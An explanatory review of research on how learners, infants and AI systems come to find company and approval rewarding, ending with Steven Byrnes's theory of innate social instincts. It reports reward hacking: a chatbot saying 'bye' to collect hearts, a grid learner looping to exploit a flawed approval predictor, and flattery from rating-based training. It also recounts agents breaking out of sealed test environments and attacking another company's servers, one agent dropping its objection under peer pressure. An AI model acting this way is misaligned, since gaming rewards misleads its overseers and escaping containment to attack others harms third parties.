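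| | Face | Voice | Contingency | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.075 |
| Looped video | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Squeaking toy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Responsive animated face | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The learner gets more reward from the video than from the caregiver. Giving contingency more weight lowers the video's reward but raises the toy's. No set of nonnegative weights makes the caregiver more rewarding than both. A learner that split its time equally between the video and the toy would average 0.5 on every cue, and the caregiver scores no higher than that on any of them, so either the video or the toy must be at least as rewarding as she is.

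Multiplying the scores ranks the caregiver above the video and the toy, because each of those scores zero on at least one measure. But a parent singing from the next room would earn no reward, because the learner can't see a face. A single faulty detector could also reduce the whole reward to zero, and Kingsford's voice programs were wrong about two-thirds of the time.

The animated face gets the highest reward by either method because it has the highest possible score on every cue. The same would be true under any rule in which a higher score on a cue never reduces the reward. Gergely and Watson's proposal that older infants prefer imperfect contingency suggests a rule that does not meet this condition. The rule replaces the contingency score *c* with 4*c*(1 − *c*), which is 1 when *c* is 0.5 and falls to 0 when *c* is 0 or 1. In the weighted sum, the caregiver then gets 0.64, the video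 and the animated face get 0.60 each, and the toy gets 0. However, the animated face would overtake the caregiver if it were programmed to ignore the learner occasionally.

### A need for company

All these rules pay the same for the tenth hour of company as for the first. Mice behave differently, seeking more contact the longer they have been alone and losing interest once they have had enough. *Homeostatic* reward reproduces this pattern. The learner has one or more needs, each with a *set point*, the level at which the need is satisfied. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, define the learner's *drive* as its overall distance from its set points, and reward as any reduction in that distance:

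drive = (sum of |set point − level|^*m*)^(1/*n*)

reward = drive before − drive after

The numbers *m* and *n* control the shape of the drive. Yoshida and colleagues discuss bodily needs such as food and warmth, but an engineer could treat company in the same way. Suppose the set point for company is 10, each visit adds 3, *m* is 4 and *n* is 2. With only one need, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A learner at level 4 has a drive of 36. One visit takes it to level 7, where the drive falls to 9, so the reward is 27. A second visit takes it to level 10 and gives a reward of 9. A third overshoots the set point and gives a reward of −9.

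One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If the lonely learner at level 4 is also 10 units short of energy, the same formula lowers the reward for the first visit from about 27 to about 6, so the learner would look for a charger before looking for company.

Homeostatic reward also stops a learner from gaining reward by neglecting itself. A machine that stays away from people in order to enjoy being comforted later gains nothing overall, because the reward is negative while its need grows, and this loss cancels the reward from the comfort. This works only if the designer counts losses as well as gains. The learner must also observe its own needs, as *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) notes. Otherwise the reward for the same visit would change from day to day for no reason the learner could detect.

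According to Akalin and Loutfi, the most common form of built-in motivation in social robots is keeping an internal state near its best level. That state does not always represent a social need. *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) describes a robot called Reachy with needs for food, drink and stimulation, each with a set point of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reachy makes a babbling sound for whichever need is furthest from its set point, and a person has to work out what the sound means and offer a toy biscuit, a drink or a teddy bear. Reachy depends on people in much the way that infants do according to the learned-value theory. It has no need for company itself, so a machine that handed out the right objects would meet its needs equally well.

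*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) adds *vulnerability* to homeostatic agents, meaning the worse an agent's condition becomes, the harder it is to recover. A need for company could work the same way if loneliness made a learner less able to approach people, as prolonged isolation seems to do to young mice.

A set point limits how much company a learner seeks, but does not determine what counts as company. If the learner measures company by faces, voices and contingency, the animated face will satisfy its need for company faster than the caregiver does, and a visit from her will then bring zero or negative reward. The cloth tunnel had a similar effect on Liu and colleagues' mice.

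## Training machines on people's reactions

Kingsford scored smiles and angry voices but never trained a robot on the scores. Other researchers have trained machines on people's reactions, but their aim is usually narrower than making a machine that enjoys company. They use a smile or a frown as evidence of how well the machine has just done, so that nobody has to stop and grade it.

### Smiles at sketches

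Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, worked with Sketch RNN, a neural network that turns a list of 128 numbers into a line drawing of something like a cat or a rhinoceros. They showed 334 of its drawings to 28 people while webcams filmed the viewers' faces. An existing program scored each face for amusement, contentment, surprise, sadness and concentration. The researchers adjusted these scores for each person's average expression, because people's faces differ at rest.

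A pilot with seven people had shown which expressions to aim for. People gave higher ratings to sketches that made them look contented (a correlation of 0.58) or amused (0.55), and lower ratings to those that made them look sad (−0.41) or frown in concentration (−0.58).

The training used two additional networks. One learned to predict viewers' expressions from the 128 numbers used to generate a drawing. The other learned to alter a random list of numbers so that the first network predicted more amusement and contentment, and less sadness and concentration. Fewer than 70 drawings of each subject were enough for the training.

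The researchers then mixed the new drawings with drawings from the original Sketch RNN. In a double-blind test with 76 people, the new ones produced more amusement and less sadness. Contentment and concentration also changed in the intended directions, but not reliably. When 79 other people chose between pairs of drawings, they preferred the new one 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770).

Viewers' facial expressions were a noisy signal. Some people smiled at the idea that a computer could draw, or at themselves on the webcam feed, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. Viewers also tended to look sadder the more sketches they had seen, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session.

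The experiment shows that feedback from people's faces is better than no feedback, but not how it compares with ratings, because the researchers did not train a version on ratings. Jaques and colleagues also suggest that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against their interests. Their experiment can't test this, because a sketch of a crab that pleases people can't also harm them.

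### Frowns at a bad driver

A viewer who frowns at a single drawing is probably reacting to that drawing. When a machine takes a series of actions, it also has to work out which of them caused the frown. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, studied this problem with a simple game. A bus drives around a grid, earning 6 points for picking up a passenger and losing 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car.

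The researchers filmed 17 people watching the bus drive badly. They paid the viewers in proportion to the bus's earnings, which gave them a reason to care, and told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. Earlier experiments had instead asked people to teach through facial expressions.

Six of the researchers first tried the task intended for the machine, to test whether people could do it. They watched each observer's face beside a version of the game that disguised the objects, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. On average they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best got 78%, and one did worse than chance.

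The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from an observer's head movements and facial muscles, which of the three rewards the observer had just seen. The network receives no information about the game, so in principle it can interpret faces during other tasks. To learn a task, the machine first treats all six possible rankings of the three objects as equally likely, then updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule after each reaction.

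Suppose the bus reaches an object and the network gives a 50% chance that the observer saw the best outcome, 30% the middle one and 20% the worst. If it gives the same probabilities on four visits to that kind of object, the probability that the object is the best one is 0.5⁴/(0.5⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.2⁴), or 87%. Weak evidence adds up quickly if the errors are independent. But an observer who smiles throughout because the game is silly causes the same error every time, so each visit raises the probability the machine assigns to the wrong answer.

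The network ranked the objects better than chance on recordings that the researchers had held back. They then let the bus learn live from ten new people. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a bus driving at random, a weak baseline, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best driving. The network also helped rank eight recordings of a robot arm sorting rubbish. When the researchers averaged its readings across observers, its ranking correlated at 0.70 with the true one.

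Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. A reaction may also come well after the event, or before it if the observer sees a crash coming. The network therefore examines a window of time around each event, which delays its output. The observers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to watch. In a kitchen, a robot would first have to work out whether a frown was a reaction to something the robot had done.

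### Later work with faces, brains and mice

Both experiments were early demonstrations on small tasks, and reading the faces of strangers is still difficult. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used a camera worn around the neck to film people watching videos, some of which showed a robot or a person making a mistake. Their best program distinguished reactions to mistakes from other moments with 66% accuracy when tested on people who were not in its training data, compared with about 58% for always answering "no mistake". Accuracy rose to 85% when the program trained on 5% of the data from the person being tested.

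*Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025) reports 93.5% accuracy in detecting a robot's repeated errors from the reactions of individual people talking to it. However, both teams picked their training data at random from the recordings they also used for testing, so the program had often trained on moments just before or after the ones it had to judge. When Liu's team trained it on the robot's first error and tested it on later ones, accuracy fell to 74%.

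Other researchers have looked for a cleaner signal than facial expressions. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used the electrical response in a person's brain when they notice an error. A program estimates the probability of this response, and part of the robot's reward is 1 minus that probability. After training, a simulated arm completed its task 39% of the time. It never succeeded when it was rewarded only for finishing and for avoiding collisions, and it succeeded 54% of the time with a detailed, handwritten reward function. The researchers used brain recordings from people who had watched a different robot, so they have not yet shown that the method works with a live observer.

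Language models have a simpler source of feedback, because their users are already at a computer. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the gaze and mouse movements of people comparing two chatbots' answers. When predicting which answer a person preferred, a program given only the text was right 55% of the time, and one also given gaze and mouse movements was right 64% of the time. When the researchers trained eight small language models on such predictions, mouse data without gaze worked best, improving answers by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the models had learned from errors in the eye-tracking.

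People also react by writing another message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a way to train directly on these follow-ups. If a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the second message is unrelated to the email's quality, and the method barely changes the model. This partly addresses the problem of the frown in the kitchen.

### A million hearts and a simulated friend

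The largest experiment on real reactions comes from Meta, whose chatbot lets users put a heart on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a *reward model*, a network that predicts how much reward an output deserves. They trained it on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart, to estimate the probability that a new reply would get one. They then trained a chatbot using this estimate as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

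In a live test, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the original, a rise from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. The proportion of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. A version with a smaller weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the original, and its helpfulness score fell by only 4%.

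Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, replaced the people with a language model. It plays someone who wants emotional support and, after each reply, updates that person's mood score from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the model in training. The trained model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and its score for casual chat, which was not part of its training, rose from 37.8 to 62.1. By default the same language model played the users in training and in the tests, so the improvement may partly reflect learning what that model responds to. We can't tell from the experiment whether real people would feel better.

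### When the caregiver leaves

All these systems need a person, or a stand-in for one, to supply the reward or to train a model that predicts it. Children keep doing many of the things their parents praised even when no parent is there. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose that a child learns to predict its caregiver's approval, and that the prediction itself becomes rewarding when the caregiver is away.

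The learner moves around a five-by-five grid that contains three obstacles and a green square. It can turn or step forward. It loses 0.045 in reward for each step forward, and the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 when it reaches the green square. The positions then change and the learner starts again, until the episode ends after 20 steps.

Walking five squares to the goal earns 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175 when the caregiver is present. Without the caregiver, the same walk earns −0.225, so the learner does better by never stepping forward. An ordinary reinforcement learner trained for 6,000 episodes with the caregiver learned to reach the green square, but it soon stopped going there after the caregiver left.

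The proposed solution adds an internal reward:

total reward = *R*ₑ + *P* × *R*ₛ + (1 − *P*) × *R*ᵢ

*R*ₑ is the reward from the environment, which here is only a penalty for moving, and *R*ₛ is the reward from the caregiver. *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. *R*ᵢ comes from a second neural network, which takes the learner's situation and action as input and predicts the reward the caregiver would have given. While the caregiver is present, the learner stores the rewards it receives and trains this network to minimise the squared difference between *R*ₛ and *R*ᵢ. Most moves bring no reward from the caregiver, so the researchers balanced the training examples to stop the network from predicting zero every time.

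After the caregiver left, learners with the internal network kept reaching the green square as often as learners whose caregiver had stayed. This alone isn't a strong result, because switching off learning when the caregiver left would also have preserved the habit. A more interesting test placed learners that had trained with one obstacle in unfamiliar grids with five, without a caregiver. Those that continued to learn from the internal reward did better than those whose learning the researchers had switched off. They did not differ significantly from learners that still received the caregiver's real rewards, though with only ten runs of each kind, the test could have missed a small difference.

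The internal reward may transfer to new grids because the network only has to recognise that reaching a green square earns approval, which is easier than finding the whole sequence of correct moves needed to get there. Similarly, a child who knows what a tidy room looks like can work out how to tidy an unfamiliar one.

### Learning to help, and learning the wrong thing

In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second character reached the green square. A boulder blocked that character's path, and the learner could pick up the boulder and move it. Learners without the internal network stopped helping once the caregiver had left, but those with it continued to help in new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" people get from behaving altruistically. However, the second character has no feelings or needs in the simulation. The learner came to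 value a character's arrival at a square, and would presumably have learned to value a ball rolling there in the same way.

The method failed when the internal network had too little training data. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the usual amount and then removed the caregiver. The learner's internal reward rose, but the learner reached fewer green squares. It had found places where the network wrongly predicted approval, and it walked in loops to collect the reward. The error went uncorrected because there was no caregiver to withhold approval.

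More experience with the caregiver reduces this danger. The network's prediction error fell roughly tenfold each time the number of rewards it had seen doubled. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when a little more feedback is no longer worth providing. A gradual departure might also help. The formula can represent a caregiver who comes and goes, and occasional visits could reveal that a learner is walking in loops, but the researchers tested only a single, permanent departure.

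They identify another problem that more data might not solve. A caregiver would naturally praise the learner for moving the boulder, because that completes its part of the job. The learner could then conclude that moving boulders is the goal, and keep moving them when nobody needs to get past. Marklund and colleagues analysed this error, in which a learner treats a means as an end. To avoid it, the learner would have to work out why the caregiver approved.

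### Ratings and relationships

Developers train chatbots in much the same way, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Paid raters compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give a higher score to the answer they prefer. A common version assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point more than B, and to 88% if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as well as possible. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly.

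Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note the resemblance and describe the raters as acting in a "caregiver-like role". In both cases, one network predicts approval and another learns to obtain it, so the learner will exploit any mistake in the prediction. For example, the learner in the grid walked in loops, Meta's chatbot said "bye", and chatbots trained on ratings can learn to flatter. A caregiver's approval is no safer, because parents can also approve of something that only looks good.

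Developers can ask raters to judge the quality they want, such as accuracy, whereas a caregiver is usually just trying to hold a conversation. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) tested what a learner can get from a caregiver's ordinary replies. They trained small language models on speech to children and built reward models from parents' recorded responses. Each reward model predicted how strongly a child's sentence would elicit one kind of response. They then trained the language models to produce sentences that the reward models scored highly. The table shows how this changed the chance that a sentence was grammatical, in percentage points, for models first trained on one million or ten million words.

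| Response that the model learned to elicit | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence pattern | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Not asking "what?" or "huh?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Saying "okay" or "yeah" | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Expressing warmth or delight | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Staying on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The effects of "okay" and "yeah" were too small to be statistically reliable. Parents are more likely to reuse a pattern when the child has got it right, so reusing a pattern gives information about grammar even if the parent isn't trying to teach. Delight gives much less, since charming mistakes also delight parents, and rewarding it led the models to produce longer sentences instead. Rewarding on-topic replies made grammar worse, possibly because parents often stay on topic by rephrasing a mistake correctly.

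None of the parents' responses reliably helped the models in a separate test, where they had to choose between a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. A reward that the researchers designed to target grammatical errors did help. Feedback designed to teach a specific skill seems to teach it better than a parent's natural reactions.

A caregiver has other advantages. Parents see the same child every day, and the experiments on robot errors suggest that a person's reactions are much easier to read after some practice with that person. Parents also live with the results of what they encourage, while a paid rater may never see the chatbot again. Cui and colleagues had to create such a stake by tying the observers' pay to the bus's earnings. And parents keep responding as the child changes. A child who said "bye" in every other sentence would charm its parents at first but annoy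 them within days, whereas a reward model trained on last month's heart reactions will keep predicting hearts for the same behavior.

An engineer could give a rating system most of these advantages by recruiting long-term users as raters, personalising the reward model and retraining it often. That would make predictions of approval more accurate but wouldn't make the learner value the person who approves. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, the caregiver is only a source of numbers, so the learner would behave the same way if a vending machine beside the green square gave the same reward of 0.4. The formula assumes that approval is rewarding and does not explain why.

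## How innate circuits could attach reward to learned ideas about people

The learner in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid finds approval rewarding because its programmers put approval into the reward formula. Genes can't do this so directly for a child, because they can't describe a particular mother's smile or the thought that a teacher admired an essay. Children learn about mothers, teachers and essays after birth. Steven Byrnes has been trying since 2019 to explain how the brain makes such thoughts rewarding. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) describes in detail how simple reactions to faces and voices could lead people to care what others feel. He hopes to build something similar into machines. The preprint began as a blog post in 2024 and reached its third version in May 2026.

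### A small controller for a large learner

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem*, mainly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random connections and learns everything it contains during the person's life. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits specified by genes. These circuits produce innate reactions, such as flinching, and innate drives, such as hunger. In the maze example, the Learning Subsystem would be the neural network, and the Steering Subsystem would hold the one-line reward function.

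Recent maps of the brain's cells give this division some support. Chen and Macosko, in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most kinds of neuron. They propose that this difference reflects a fundamental division between algorithms. We would expect this pattern if Byrnes's account is right, because separate circuits for hunger, thirst and fear need many specialised parts, while a general learning algorithm can repeat a few parts millions of times. But the pattern doesn't show that the cortex starts out blank, because genes could also build knowledge into the connections between a few kinds of cell.

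Anthony Zador, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, applies a similar picture of the brain to AI. In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), he argues that a small set of wants has lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Language models, by contrast, learn mostly from text. A final round of training then rewards helpful, harmless behaviour, but its effects are easy to remove.

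Zador's example is an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were working on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly in its own sealed environment. They broke out and began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined a several-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm, but went back to work when another agent urged it on. In Zador's view, the agents knew the attack was harmful but did not care. He says that a system *knows* an action is harmful if it represents that fact somewhere inside itself, and *cares* if the fact changes what it does.

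By that definition, caring is a matter of degree. The harm briefly changed what one agent did, and a few others walked away. Most of the agents lacked a desire strong enough to withstand another agent's encouragement.

Hunger is an example of a want that does last. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of his introductory series, Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that responds when an animal is undernourished. These neurons produce the feeling of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. They contain no information about shops or restaurants. The Learning Subsystem learns where to find food, and the reward sustains the search.

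Hunger shows that a small innate circuit can govern a large learned system when it has a reliable sensor. The body can measure its own energy stores, and the tongue and stomach can detect a meal. But no organ detects whether a friend is pleased, so a drive to care about people would need some substitute for the sensor.

### Thoughts without labels

A girl might be thrilled to hear from a friend that Xiu likes her, but feel nothing, or dread, if the friend named Fang instead. In Byrnes's account, both thoughts are patterns of activity in her cortex, and neither comes with a label that the Steering Subsystem could use. Some parts of the cortex deal with sounds and others with sights, so a pattern's location gives a rough clue to its meaning. But the thoughts about Xiu and Fang involve the same kinds of information, so location can't distinguish them.

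The *symbol grounding problem* is how an innate circuit can respond to the right learned concepts when those concepts are unlabelled. Genes can't solve it by wiring the neurons for "Xiu likes me" to a reward circuit, because nothing determines in advance which neurons those will be. Learning alone can't solve it either, because learning needs a signal that indicates when an answer is right or wrong, and some part of the brain has to compute that signal.

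Byrnes doesn't believe that people are born with any of these concepts, though he admits that it is possible. A critic might conclude that the problem has no solution and so they must be. Byrnes defends his view mainly by showing how a brain that learns its concepts from scratch could still have social instincts, starting with a much simpler animal.

### How a gosling could learn to follow a boot

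In *imprinting*, goslings follow a conspicuous object that they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The object is almost always their mother, but without her they will follow another animal, a box or a boot.

Byrnes suggests that the gosling has a *predictor*, a small learning circuit that takes in what the bird sees and scores how much it looks like the mother. The scores are meaningless at first. During the critical period, a crude detector in the brainstem fires whenever something vaguely mother-like is in view, and its signal trains the predictor to give a high score to whatever the bird is looking at. When the period ends, the training stops for good. The Steering Subsystem then rewards the gosling for being near whatever gets a high score, and for planning to get near it.

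The rule that Atzil and colleagues use for learning about relief also works here, with the detector's signal in place of relief. If the signal is 1 and the learning rate τ is 0.2, a boot's score rises from 0 to 0.2 after one lesson, 0.36 after two and 0.89 after ten. At 16 hours τ falls to zero, so the boot keeps its score of 0.89 permanently, even if the mother then walks past.

In Byrnes's sketch, the genes specify a crude detector and a connection from the predictor to the reward circuit, but no picture of the mother. The reward circuit treats any signal on that connection as "mother". The predictor learns the details, using the detector's output as the label. Morton and Johnson's theory of newborns also combines a crude detector with a learning system, but in its simplest version the detector only affects where the baby looks. In Byrnes's sketch, the detector also trains a circuit that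 controls reward.

The design is attractive to an engineer because the crude detector has to work for only three hours, but a mistake made in those hours lasts for life. Byrnes presents the sketch as an exercise and says he hasn't read enough about imprinting to know whether it is correct.

### Reading another person's feelings

Recognising that a mother is pleased is harder than recognising her. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes four ingredients that he thinks the human brain uses to solve this harder problem.

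The brainstem contains innate circuits that detect simple patterns in sight, sound, touch and smell. One may respond to the way a spider skitters, so it would also fire at a centipede but miss a spider that sits still. Byrnes argues that nearly all animals have similar detectors for *conspecifics*, members of their own species, because they innately treat conspecifics differently when they mate, fight, huddle or care for young. In people, the cues would include faces, voices and ways of walking. He proposes that all these conspecific detectors switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag.

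People can become frightened when told there is a spider behind them, even though no spider detector has fired. Byrnes explains this with short-term predictors, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, that learn which thoughts tend to accompany each innate reaction. Eventually the prediction can trigger the reaction without the detector. In the same way, thinking about an absent friend can switch on the conspecific flag.

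Predictions can also override an innate reaction. In Byrnes's sketch of small children's fear of strangers, the detectors signal only that an adult is present, and the default response is fear. If the stranger stays and plays without anything bad happening, the fear fades and the predictors learn to expect fun. At the next meeting, this expectation prevents the fear. Byrnes isn't sure that human children work this way, but his sketch shows how one innate circuit could produce opposite reactions to a stranger and a familiar adult.

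Suppose someone is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears. A predictor that was always learning might link the fright to the singer. Byrnes proposes that the spider detector first forces attention onto the spider, which interrupts the daydream, and that the predictor learns only after that. While the person is imagining or remembering something, the predictor still produces an output, but its learning rate is zero or close to it. The Steering Subsystem can therefore influence what the predictors learn without access to the meaning of the person's thoughts.

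**Reading out a feeling.** The last ingredient reverses this use of attention. People learn concepts of feelings, such as stress, partly by sensing the state of their own bodies. While they pay attention to the body, a predictor learns that the concept of stress goes with actual stress. By learning this simple association, the predictor can translate an unlabelled concept in the cortex into a signal that the Steering Subsystem can use.

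Now suppose the person notices a colleague, Zoe, and the conspecific flag comes on. Byrnes proposes that attention to the person's own body drops for a fraction of a second. The cortex's concepts of feelings no longer have to match that body, so they settle on whatever fits the person's other thoughts, which are about Zoe. If Zoe looks tense, the concept of stress becomes active and the predictor signals stress. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem can treat that signal as information about Zoe.

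The brain must also separately predict how Zoe will make the person feel, so Byrnes proposes at least two predictors of bodily arousal. One learns from the sight of people and situations and the other from concepts of feelings, so their outputs can differ.

| Who walks in | Arousal predicted from the sight of them | Arousal predicted from concepts of feelings |
|---|---|---|
| A calm boss who usually causes stress | High | Low |
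| A tense friend who rarely causes stress | Low | High |

Byrnes calls the second kind of signal a *transient empathetic simulation*. It is fast and involuntary, and doesn't require imagining being Zoe. It can be as simple as an association between her expression and the idea of stress. It doesn't necessarily make anyone kind, since envy and spite also depend on registering what another person feels.

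This idea depends on the variable learning rate. Suppose watching someone get punched is similar enough to being punched that it produces a flinch signal of 0.3. Nothing hits the observer, so a predictor that was always learning would treat the 0.3 as an error. With τ at 0.2, watching ten punches would reduce the signal to 0.03. In Byrnes's scheme, the predictor does not learn while attention is away from the observer's own body, so the signal stays at 0.3.

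The mechanism would work only for feelings. The Steering Subsystem has signals for arousal, pain and temperature because it uses them to run the person's own body. No innate circuit has a response to saxophones, so the mechanism would not produce a reaction when a person works out that Zoe is looking at one. A baby would also have to learn about its own feelings before it could react to anyone else's in this way, so newborns' interest in faces could provide only the first ingredient.

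### Sympathy and approval from one circuit

Byrnes describes the division into subsystems, the detectors and the short-term predictors as rock-solid. He feels "pretty good" about the newer ideas on attention and reading out feelings. The circuits he builds from these parts are much more speculative and, in his words, "oversimplified at best".

His main example is a circuit for compassion and spite. He presents it as a diagram, but a simple formula captures the idea:

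reward = importance × friendship × how good the other person seems to feel

*Importance* is the brief jump in bodily arousal on noticing someone, which is larger for a boss than for a neighbour. *Friendship* is positive for friends and negative for enemies. If importance is 2, friendship is 1 and a friend's apparent pleasure is 0.5, the reward is their product, 1. If the friend seems equally unhappy, the reward is −1. For an enemy with a friendship score of −1, the signs reverse, so the enemy's misery is rewarding. The formula leaves out at least one complication, that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

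Byrnes doesn't fully explain what sets the friendship score, but he suggests that it rises when thoughts of a person accompany good things, including non-social ones such as food. A baby could therefore come to like its mother through learned value, because she feeds it, and an innate circuit could then make her happiness rewarding to the baby. A milk vending machine might also acquire learned value, but its happiness could not become rewarding unless the baby thought the machine had feelings.

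Byrnes calls the result *Sympathy Reward* when the circuit responds to how a friend feels in general, and *Approval Reward* when the friend's feeling is about the person who has the circuit. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* adds the corresponding rewards for enemies.

| | How they feel in general | How they feel about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure is rewarding | Approval Reward: their pleasure in oneself is rewarding |
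| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering is rewarding | Provocation Reward: their annoyance with oneself is rewarding |

The formula has no term for whom the other person is thinking about, so it is not obvious how it could produce Approval Reward. Byrnes's answer is eye contact. If Zoe looks someone in the eye, she is almost certainly thinking about them, whereas they can hear her voice or see her walking down the street without her knowing that they exist. He believes the brainstem has a detector for receiving eye contact, which switches on the conspecific flag and raises arousal. The circuit is therefore most active when Zoe's feelings are likely to be about the person she is looking at, and that person learns to want her to be pleased *with them*. The same happens when she turns to face someone or says "hey".

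Byrnes thinks that compassion and the desire for admiration vary fairly independently between people, even if one circuit produces both rewards, because people differ in what usually sets off the circuit. If 90 of every 100 activations in one child came when somebody was looking at the child, most of the reward would follow thoughts of being liked. If 90 in another child came from glimpses of people busy with something else, most of the reward would follow thoughts of other people being happy.

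He uses this idea to explain why many autistic people, as he understands it, care less about being admired but have fairly typical levels of compassion. Many find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, but still react strongly to people at the edge of their vision. He also predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to want status more than they feel compassion, but he hasn't checked this. These explanations show that the theory can fit differences between people, but they don't test it.

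The theory also has to explain why some people's approval matters more than others'. Byrnes used to think we want someone to like us in proportion to how much we like them. He now thinks this desire depends on how important the encounter feels. His nine-year-old son longed to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. One family's experience is weak evidence, and it doesn't distinguish the two explanations well, since the boy presumably also liked his parents more than the four-year-old.

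Approval can remain rewarding when nobody is there, because the predictors respond to thoughts. A child may feel proud when imagining how pleased a parent, or even a cartoon character, would be. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner kept pursuing approval using a network that predicted its caregiver's rewards, and short-term predictors would do a similar job in the brain. Byrnes thinks imagined approval gradually becomes part of a person's self-image, so that they take pride in being honest, for example.

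### Evidence and objections

Much of the theory remains untested. Byrnes doesn't know where the conspecific flag is, though his best guess is a cluster of neurons in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. To find it, he suggests locating the innate face detector, tracing where it sends its signals, and testing the destinations one by one. Even locating the detector is difficult. He expects visual detectors to be in the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem, but says they could be partly or entirely in the region next to it. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would help, and he thinks one is possible within years.

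The mouse neurons that respond to isolation and reunion support the broader claim that the hypothalamus holds social drives. Yoshida and colleagues add that dopamine seems to track social rewards much as it tracks primary ones. These findings are about an animal's own need for company, which could exist without any mechanism for detecting what another animal feels.

Experiments on helping are more relevant. Byrnes cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), who found that rats choose a maze arm that helps another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats free a trapped companion only if they are friendly towards it. The second result resembles his friendship score. But he points out that rats may help simply because they find other rats' happy squeaks rewarding, in which case the drive would need only a detector for squeaks. He has found no clear evidence that rats go out of their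 way to spite other rats, so the negative half of the circuit might not exist in rodents.

Another objection is that the desire for approval could be entirely learned, as Atzil and colleagues' account would suggest. Byrnes thinks it is innate for several reasons. Children want admiration from an early age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. He would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. He also believes the desire exists in every culture but varies greatly between people, and is almost absent in some psychopaths. He would expect this pattern in an innate drive such as hunger, but not in a useful learned habit such as scratching an itch with the fingernails, which nearly everyone picks up.

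These arguments are suggestive, but learned value could explain most of the evidence behind them. Parents usually smile before giving a child food, comfort or help, so smiles could stay rewarding even when no help follows. Admiration from famous people may also have brought benefits often enough that people value it even when it brings none. The variation between people is harder to explain this way, though some people might be slower to learn from social rewards.

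The proposed shifts of attention might also seem implausible, since people don't notice losing touch with their bodies when they see a face, or going blind when they picture something. Byrnes replies that attention can move within a fraction of a second, and that people are poor judges of how much they are aware of. They often miss large changes to a scene. The cortex can also recover what happened half a second earlier, which would hide any gap. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves introspection unable to test the theory. Researchers would need fast recordings from the right neurons, which nobody has yet identified.

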